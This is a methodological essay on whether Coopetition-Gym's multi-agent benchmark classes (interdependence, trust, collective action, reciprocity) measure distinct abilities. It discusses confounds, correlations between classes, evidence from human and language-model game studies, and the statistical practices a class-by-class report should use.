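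The classes also differ in whether a run can end early. According to Coopetition-Gym's documentation, this can happen in four of the five interdependence environments and four of the five trust environments, but in only one collective-action environment and no reciprocity environment. An agent that ruins a relationship in the first ten steps of TrustDilemma can lose all the payoffs from the other ninety, whereas in ReciprocalDilemma it keeps playing and can recover. RecoveryRace also ends when the agents rebuild trust, so agents that recover faster collect fewer payoffs and score lower unless the software adds a bonus for finishing.

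Group size would be easy to equalise. DynamicPartnerSelection, TeamProduction and IndirectReciprocity already have four agents in Pant and Yu's study, and the number in ReputationMarket is adjustable. Setting it to four would give each class one environment of the same size. If the differences between classes then disappeared, group size would probably have caused them.

### Switching a mechanism off

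If a class measures how agents handle a mechanism, switching that mechanism off should change which agents do well. The published formula makes this look unlikely for reciprocity. The reciprocity term can add or remove at most 1.6 per partner per step, and about 0.5 at more typical values. ISAC's returns in the class average about 1,000 per step, so removing the term would hardly affect them.

But the software may use a different rule. Coopetition-Gym's documentation page *ReciprocalDilemma-v0* describes the reward as the base payoff multiplied by a reciprocity factor. The page doesn't give the factor's size, but if it could vary by even 10% in either direction, a payoff of 150 would rise or fall by 15, almost thirty times the typical effect of the printed term. The page also says the factor lowers the defector's reward, whereas the printed formula lowers the reward of the partner that the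 defector let down. The small size of the printed term therefore doesn't show that reciprocity has no effect in these environments.

The mechanisms are also hard to remove one at a time. Because Pant and Yu multiply reciprocity by trust, setting trust to zero would switch off reciprocity as well. A researcher could instead hold trust nearly constant by setting its rates of change close to zero, since the software doesn't accept rates of exactly zero.

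In Pant and Yu's published results, the comparison closest to a removal experiment is between TeamProduction and LoyaltyTeam, which is the same game with loyalty added.

| | With loyalty | Without loyalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAC's return | 124,120 | 90,548 | −27% |
| Return of the best constant policy for the group | 123,359 | 89,390 | −28% |
| ISAC's lead over that policy | 0.6% | 1.3% | |

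Removing loyalty lowers the returns of ISAC and the constant policy by about the same percentage, so it mainly changes how many points are available. The other algorithms might respond differently, but only a change in their ranking would show that LoyaltyTeam tests something TeamProduction doesn't.

Switching from the integrated to the private reward also removes each class's extra term. Pant and Yu report that this raised the standard deviation of returns between training runs, as a fraction of their mean, by a median of 0.12 in collective action and 0.03 in interdependence. But the switch removes partners' payoffs at the same time, and those matter more in larger groups.

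Pant and Yu also tested whether agents could gain by defecting late in a run. All agents cooperated at half their endowment until one of them stopped. In 504 such tests, the defector never gained at its partners' expense. Pant and Yu suggest that the trust multiplier helps reciprocity environments resist this kind of exploitation.

Ordinary payoffs could explain the result without any trust or reciprocity. Under the interdependence formula, two agents with equal shares and endowments of 100 each earn about 145 if both invest 50. An agent that stops investing earns only 100, because it also loses the private benefit of its own investment. In TeamProduction, an agent's payoff falls from 132 to 128 if it drops from 25 to 0 while its three teammates stay at 25. In both cases, complete defection is a bad choice even for a purely selfish agent.

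Partial defection would be a better test. In the two-agent example, an agent that invests 25 instead of 50 earns about 152. Pant and Yu found gains of up to 0.41% in six environments when the defector reduced its cooperation gradually. Repeating those tests with and without the mechanism would show how much it discourages defection.

### Changing the incentives for language models

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed the payoffs of familiar games to see whether language models followed the new incentives. It used twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

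One of the games was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of 100 points. If the responder rejects the offer, both normally get nothing. In Bin Tareaf's altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject offers below 40 and accept higher ones. Every model faced the same series of offers from 10 to 50 in both versions.

Only one of the twelve models changed from rejecting to accepting at the right point. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40. Two others rejected almost everything in the normal game, where accepting is always the better choice. A researcher needs both versions because, in the altered version alone, a habit of rejecting offers could look like a sensible response to the payoffs.

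Bin Tareaf also altered a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating was always the better choice. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end makes sense in the ordinary game, but here it only lowered the model's score. The model may have learned the pattern from descriptions of the ordinary game. In a reciprocity class, these defections would wrongly count as a response to the partner or to the end of the game.

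### Do scores agree more within classes?

If trust is a distinct ability, an algorithm's results in two trust environments should agree more closely with each other than with its results in a collective-action environment. Pant and Yu's paper gives average returns by class, so readers can compare classes but not environments within a class.

A rank correlation measures how similar the algorithms' rankings are in two classes, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The correlations in the table are calculated from the published averages for the 15 trained algorithms that can run in every environment. Two of the 60 averages are unclear, and both are ranked last, consistent with those algorithms' poor results elsewhere.

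| | Trust | Collective action | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interdependence** | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| **Trust** | | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| **Collective action** | | | 0.73 |

The classes rank the algorithms very similarly. Collective action differs most, partly because three algorithms have no usable score in ApacheProject, which lowers their averages. Without those three algorithms, the lowest correlation rises from 0.65 to 0.80.

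The correlations don't match Pant and Yu's division into structural and processual classes particularly well. The two structural classes, interdependence and collective action, have the lowest correlation in the table, and the highest is between interdependence and reciprocity, which is a processual class.

Factor analysis and related methods are used to look for a few underlying differences that could explain many scores. In the simplest version, principal component analysis, a single component accounts for about 86% of the variation in these ranks. This component probably reflects how well the algorithms learn in general, because several scored below random play, and an algorithm that fails to learn will do badly on any social problem.

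Among the six algorithms with the highest average returns, the correlations range from −0.20 to 0.94. The classes may therefore be better at distinguishing good algorithms from each other than from bad ones. But choosing algorithms by their average can lower the correlations, because an algorithm that is weak in one class has to be strong in another to reach the top six.

The only evidence on whether environments in the same class agree is whether independent or centralised training did better in each. The same type of training led in all five interdependence environments and in four of the five collective-action environments. If a coin toss decided each leader, at least four of five environments would agree 37.5% of the time, and all five would agree 6% of the time. Results varied more within the trust and reciprocity classes. Pant and Yu attribute this to those classes mixing equal with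 unequal partners, and pairs with larger groups.

Comparing individual environments would be more informative. TrustDilemma and ReciprocalDilemma are almost matched, since both are 100-step Prisoner's Dilemmas for two equal agents. Coopetition-Gym's documentation distinguishes them by speed, with trust changing over 10 to 20 steps or more and reciprocity responding within five. If trust and reciprocity are separate abilities, TrustDilemma should rank the algorithms more like RecoveryRace, another two-agent trust environment, than like ReciprocalDilemma. Pant and Yu have released the individual results, so anyone could check this without retraining the algorithms.

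### Evidence from people and language models

People's behaviour seems to have a common element across social problems. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Humans Display a 'Cooperative Phenotype' That Is Domain General and Temporally Stable*, collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people. Those who cooperated more in one game tended to cooperate more in others, and the correlations were about as strong when the decisions were made an average of 124 days apart. But people who cooperated more were no more likely to punish others for breaking a norm.

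In *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) found similar correlations among more than 7,000 people from Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that cooperation and punishment were unrelated. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) were more sceptical about what such games measure. They reported in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* that people's choices in the games poorly explained their behaviour outside them.

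The human results suggest a different division from Pant and Yu's. Willingness to help may be one tendency that appears in several classes, and willingness to punish may be another. Coopetition-Gym puts punishment in two classes, with PublicGoods under collective action and GraduatedSanction under reciprocity. The human results also provide little direct evidence about learning algorithms, which differ mainly in how well they find rewarding behaviour and have no personal history of helping.

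Language models are a closer comparison, but Bin Tareaf's data show little sign of a common tendency. Eleven models played both a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a public-goods game. The correlation between their cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and their final-round contribution in the public-goods game is about −0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma but contributed everything in the public-goods game. Qwen3-32B cooperated 95% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma but contributed nothing in the final round of the public-goods game.

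This doesn't establish that the two games measure separate abilities. Most of the models cooperated almost all the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which leaves little variation to correlate with scores in the other game. Small changes in presentation can also matter more than the choice of game. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. A correlation between two games is hard to interpret if a model's score in one of them depends that much on the order of the actions.

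### The naming-convention study

Bin Tareaf's experiment on naming conventions shows how such a detail can produce a convincing but mistaken explanation. In the experiment, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs, and each agent proposed one of ten names. The agents scored when both proposed the same name, and each remembered its last five meetings. Bin Tareaf counted the group as having a convention once at least 95% of the last 50 meetings were matches.

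Six models reached a convention after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the rule could detect one. Detailed records survive for five of them, and in those five, all of the first 20 meetings were matches. The agents seemed to agree without negotiating, and Bin Tareaf at first concluded that they were recalling a convention instead of forming one.

But all the agents had seen the ten names in the same order, and they always chose the first. The software also counted any unreadable answer as a vote for the first name. Bin Tareaf noticed the problem while reading transcripts and repeated the experiment, shuffling the list separately for each agent and replacing unreadable answers with a random name.

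The five models still reached a convention, but they now needed 75 to 129 meetings, so some negotiation took place. They also settled on the same name as before, which means they were biased toward the name itself as well as its place in the list. Qwen2.5-7B depended much more on a name's place in the list. It reached a convention in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before.

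The original finding that these models form conventions still held after the change, but the explanation for it did not. Bin Tareaf had already tested the models with different personas, memory lengths and group sizes, but those tests did not reveal the problem because none of them changed the order of the names.

An algorithm that does well in the trust class may not have learned to manage trust. Group size and early endings also vary with the class, and either could explain the result.

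### Classes as test conditions

The classes could still be useful even if they don't measure separate abilities. Car magazines report how quickly tyres stop a car on dry, wet and icy roads. A good tyre tends to do well on all three, but drivers in rainy places still want to know the result for wet roads.

Coopetition-Gym's classes can work in the same way. MASAC ranks second of 15 in collective action and ninth in reciprocity, which matters to anyone planning to use it in either kind of situation. But the high correlations between classes mean that most algorithms have less uneven results, so the extra scores will add little to many comparisons.

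This defence requires less of the scheme, but it also limits what we can conclude from the scores. A low score in the trust class would show that an algorithm did badly in those five environments, with their group sizes, rewards and rules for ending a run. It wouldn't show that the algorithm lacks an ability to handle trust, or that it would do badly in a different trust problem.

Developers still need to know what makes one class different from another. Suppose an algorithm does badly in collective action. If free-riding is the cause, a developer might change the reward to give more weight to how the group does. If the cause is that there are more agents to keep track of, that change could make the reward harder to learn from, and training with small groups first might work better. The class score alone doesn't show which remedy to try, but running the same environment with two, four and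 six agents could.

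## What should a class-by-class report contain?

A class-by-class report should give each class score alongside the environment scores used to calculate it, with an uncertainty interval that fits the claim. Researchers need to make many of the decisions, such as which classes and scales to use, before testing, because once they have results they can easily pick the ones that suit a system they favour.

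### Before testing

Researchers should first write down what they want to claim, because the same data can support one claim better than another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports the reliability of rankings on nine benchmarks for language-model agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that scores reflect only the differences of interest. Rankings of complete systems (a model plus the software that lets it use tools) had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models, from the same data, had reliabilities of only 0.15 to 0.84. Similarly, training results may be enough to show that ISAC beats COMA in five particular environments but too few to show that independent learning suits trust problems.

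Each class also needs a written rule for membership. For example, an environment might belong to the trust class if a partner's past reliability changes later payoffs and removing the record of that reliability would change the best strategy. Two people should apply the rule separately, and the report should include how often they agreed. Registering the rule publicly, as Bin Tareaf did with a study protocol, lets readers check whether it was written before the results.

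Many environments will fit several classes, which a table can show with a row for each environment and a column for each mechanism. AppleAppStore, for example, would have a mark in all four columns. Each environment still needs one main label so that it counts only once. Researchers can then recalculate the class scores without the environments that have several marks. If a ranking changes, it depends on debatable labels.

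### Making classes comparable

Ideally, every class has the same mix of group sizes and run lengths, such as environments with two, four and six agents that all last 100 steps. Where this isn't possible, dividing returns by the number of steps and agents removes the simplest differences in scale, but learning with five partners may still be harder than learning with one. Statistical adjustment has limits too. In Coopetition-Gym, any estimate of how group size affects trust scores would depend on ReputationMarket, the only trust environment with more than two agents.

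Researchers should publish the settings file they used, because summaries can contain mistakes. Pant and Yu, for example, list five agents for ApacheProject in their summary table but six in their account of failed runs. They also list five agents for PlatformEcosystem in one place and two in another.

To make payoffs comparable, researchers can place each return between a low and a high reference policy:

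score = (return − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

A score of 0 matches the low reference and 1 matches the high one. Pant and Yu provide both references for collective action and reciprocity. In collective action, the selfish equilibrium averages 78,840 and the policy that is best for the group averages 1,295,480. On this scale, ISAC scores 0.98, COMA 0.60 and random play −0.02. These figures come from class averages, which ApacheProject dominates, so a real report should scale the returns in each environment before averaging them. The low reference may also contain the error in the selfish effort level.

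Interdependence and trust have only one reference each. Random play could serve as the low reference in all four classes. The high reference could be the best of the suite's 101 constant policies, each of which contributes a fixed fraction of its endowment at every step.

The two references must be far enough apart. In the Samsung–Sony calculation, the selfish equilibrium and the best joint investment differed by only 0.3% in combined payoff. If those were the references, a 1% change in return would move the score by more than 3 points on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1.

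### Failed and unfinished runs

Pant and Yu use different symbols for two kinds of missing result. A cross (×) means the calculations broke down, so the algorithm failed in that environment. A dagger (†) means the run didn't finish in time and might have produced a valid score with more compute. They say they fixed this rule in advance, and neither kind enters an average unnoticed.

They also record what fraction of the values logged during training are finite, because the software marked every training run that reached its last step as a "success", even if the algorithm had broken down long before. Of 8,683 training records, 68 contained invalid values.

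Leaving failures out of an average can make an unreliable algorithm look good. Under the private reward, M3DDPG produced usable returns in 10 of 13 ApacheProject runs, with those runs averaging about 213,000. Counting the three failures as zero would lower the average to about 164,000. A user may care more about the higher average if they can restart a failed run, and the lower one if they can't. A report should therefore give the failure rate and both averages.

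A report should leave out results that rest on too few runs. Bin Tareaf, for example, leaves a table entry blank if it would rest on fewer than three.

### Fixed and sampled environments

An interval around a class score can treat the environments as fixed or as a sample. If they are treated as fixed, the interval shows how much the score might change if researchers repeated the training in the same environments. If they are treated as a sample, the interval also includes how much the score might change if researchers had built different environments for the same class.

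Cybersecurity researchers have used both. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) uses a bootstrap that redraws the repeated attempts at each task but keeps the tasks fixed, because every experiment uses the same ones. *BountyBench* (2025), which tests agents on 40 security problems from 25 software repositories, redraws both the repositories and the problems within them, so each bootstrap repetition simulates a new benchmark. Pant and Yu report intervals of the fixed kind.

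In an invented example, algorithm A's lead over algorithm B in five trust environments is +19, +12, +8, −1 and −8 percentage points, an average of +6. With ten training runs per algorithm, each of the five gaps has a standard error of 2 points, which is the typical size of its chance error.

With the environments fixed, the standard error of the average is 2/√5 = 0.89. The 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is +4.2 to +7.8, so A is clearly better on average in these five environments.

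If the environments are treated as a sample of trust environments, the uncertainty in the average gap depends on how much the five gaps differ. Their standard deviation is 10.7, so the standard error of the average is 10.7/√5 = 4.8. Five values give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. It runs from −7.2 to +19.2, which means A might be worse than B in trust environments generally.

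A simple bootstrap that resamples the five environments gives an interval of −2.6 to +14.0. This is also too narrow, because five environments can't cover the full range of possible environments. Even the widest interval is valid only if the five are a random sample of trust problems, but in practice designers choose them.

Extra training runs barely reduce this kind of uncertainty. A formula in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) shows why. The variance of a result is σ² + B/J, where σ² comes from differences between test configurations, B comes from chance in individual trials, and J is the number of trials. Raising J shrinks only B/J. The table applies the same reasoning to the invented example.

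| Design | Runs per algorithm | Fixed environments | Sampled environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 environments, 10 runs each | 50 | ±1.8 | ±13.2 |
| 5 environments, 40 runs each | 200 | ±0.9 | ±13.1 |
| 10 environments, 5 runs each | 50 | ±1.8 | ±7.8 |

Four times as many runs would halve the fixed-environment interval but leave the sampled-environment interval almost unchanged. Spreading the original 50 runs over ten environments would narrow the sampled-environment interval by about 40%.

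The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction for language models in Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

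### Testing whether classes differ

Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. Two classes don't necessarily differ just because a gap is significant in one and not in the other. Andrew Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, illustrates this with two invented effects, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

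In Coopetition-Gym, for example, the lead of centralised algorithms is significant in the interdependence class (4.8%) but not in the reciprocity class (2.9%). The published intervals imply standard errors of about 1.0 and 2.1 points, so the leads differ by 1.9 points with a standard error of 2.3, which is no evidence that the classes differ. Between interdependence and trust, the gap changes by 12.5 points with a standard error of 2.8. This is a clear difference for those ten environments, though different centralised algorithms represent the two classes.

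If the gap between two systems depends on the class, statisticians call this a system-by-class interaction. To test for one, researchers should run the same two systems in every environment and compare the gaps between classes. Suppose that in five reciprocity environments, A's leads over B are +4, +1, −3, −7 and −10, for an average of −3. The trust average was +6, so the classes differ by 9 points.

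A permutation test shows how often such a difference would arise if the labels meant nothing:

1. Put all ten gaps together.
2. Split them into two groups of five in every possible way, which gives 252 splits.
3. Count the splits where the group averages differ by at least 9 points.

There are 36, or 14% of the total, so the evidence for an interaction is weak. Treating the environments as fixed would have given a difference of more than seven standard errors. The test also can't show whether a difference comes from the mechanism or from something else, such as group size.

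### Two clusters of results

When some runs end with low returns and others with high ones, the average may not describe any actual run. In PlatformEcosystem, the returns of several algorithms seemed to form one cluster at or below about 3,400 and another above 42,000. Pant and Yu checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. They decided to claim two clusters only if the test supported that claim.

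With 16 results per algorithm, the test supported two clusters for MATD3 (p = 0.004) and MADDPG (p = 0.005), but not for M3DDPG (p = 0.35). The p-value is the chance of a departure from a single peak at least this large if there were really only one peak. Testing for clusters before claiming them is a good habit, and it kept Pant and Yu from attributing two clusters to all three algorithms.

But Pant and Yu go too far when they conclude that M3DDPG's results have a single peak. The test only failed to rule out a single peak, and the different test results don't show that M3DDPG behaves differently from the other two algorithms, which is Gelman's point again. Pant and Yu also combined results from different reward configurations to get 16 per algorithm, so differences in reward could have created some of the clustering. A report should plot the individual runs for each reward configuration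 and give the size of each cluster.

### Many comparisons and noisy classes

Reporting by class multiplies the number of comparisons. Fifteen algorithms form 105 pairs, so four classes require 420 comparisons. If all the algorithms were equally good, about 21 of these would still be significant at the usual 5% level.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For one pair of algorithms in four classes, each p-value would have to be below 1.25%. The three significant gaps in Coopetition-Gym would pass this test, although the correction doesn't account for choosing the best algorithm on each side after seeing the results.

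A less strict method, Benjamini-Hochberg, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. With four p-values, it compares the smallest with 1.25%, the next with 2.5%, then 3.75% and 5%. It accepts the largest p-value within its limit and every smaller one. With p-values of 0.4%, 2%, 3% and 20%, Bonferroni would accept one finding and Benjamini-Hochberg would accept three. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for patterns that later studies will check, while Bonferroni is safer when someone will act on a single result.

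Small classes make it hard for a difference to stay significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. Four classes form six pairs, so the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.83% for each pair. With five environments per class, the lowest p-value the permutation test can give is 2/252, or 0.79%. The difference between two classes would therefore be significant only if every gap in one class were larger than every gap in the other.

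A multilevel model takes another approach by estimating all the classes together and pulling each estimate towards the overall average. The pull is stronger for noisier classes. In its simplest form, each class keeps this fraction of its distance from the average:

true variance between classes / (true variance between classes + squared standard error of the class estimate)

In the invented example, suppose the average gap over all four classes is +1 and the true class gaps have a standard deviation of 4. The trust estimate has a standard error of 4.8, so it keeps 16/(16 + 22.7) = 41% of its distance from that average and falls from +6 to +3.1. The reciprocity estimate has a standard error of 2.5, so it keeps 71% and rises from −3 to −1.8. The difference between the two classes shrinks from 9 points to 4.9.

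*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends multilevel models because analysing each domain separately leads evaluators to overstate one system's advantage in a given domain. It says conventional tests need about 20 to 30 data points per group, far more than the five environments in a Coopetition-Gym class. It also argues that a multilevel model needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons.

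That depends on a good estimate of how much the classes truly differ, which is hard to get from only four classes. If the model underestimates this variation, it will pull the estimate for a really unusual class too close to the others. Researchers should therefore also publish the original estimates and show how the results change under different assumptions about the variation between classes.

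### The published table

The main table should list every environment under its class, with its score, interval, number of runs and failures. Readers can then see whether one environment produced the class score. To compare two systems, researchers should use a bootstrap that resamples the same environments for both, so that an unusually hard environment affects both systems and partly cancels out of their difference. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that tune machine-learning settings, resamples its tasks this way and keeps the number in each category constant, so no category disappears by chance.

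The report should state whether each agent played copies of itself, familiar partners or strangers, and which reward configuration it trained under. For language models, the report should also include the full prompts. Bin Tareaf found that changes to what agents were told or how they ran, such as their persona or memory, shifted behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information differently did so in only 8 of 71, though one of those 8 was the swapped action order that strongly affected Qwen3-14B. Researchers should therefore publish their prompts and also test a few versions of them.

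If the report includes an overall score, it should give each class's weight, the scaling rule, and how much the weights could change before a different system ranked first.

### What it costs

More environments and runs take more computing. In Coopetition-Gym, a single M3DDPG run in ApacheProject took about 92 hours. But the benefit of extra runs falls quickly. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, every run took the same amount of computing, but the average uncertainty interval shrank from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five.

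Researchers can therefore do fewer repeated runs and spend the savings on a wider variety of benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine in full cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. These estimates exclude the cost of creating new benchmarks. A claim about trust also requires variety within the trust class, and designing a good trust environment could cost more than running it.

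Separate class results also give developers more rankings to quote selectively. A report can make selective quoting harder by grouping systems into tiers when their order is uncertain. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which two of 173 systems tied for first with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks and ranked the systems again. They estimated that luck had raised the winning score by 0.9 points and that 13 systems belonged in the top tier. The winner of a class with only five environments would often be even less certain. If the published table put six algorithms in the top tier for trust, readers could easily correct a developer who advertised first place.

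Once the classes are named, developers can also train for them. An algorithm might learn the quirks of five public trust environments without getting better at other trust problems. Evaluators can check for this by keeping some trust environments secret and testing the algorithm on those too. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. If an algorithm does well in both the public and the secret environments, it has probably learned something that applies to trust problems in general.

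Outsiders can't check whether a hidden environment belongs in its class. Evaluators could publish the rule for class membership from the start, then release the hidden environments after each round of testing and replace them with new ones.
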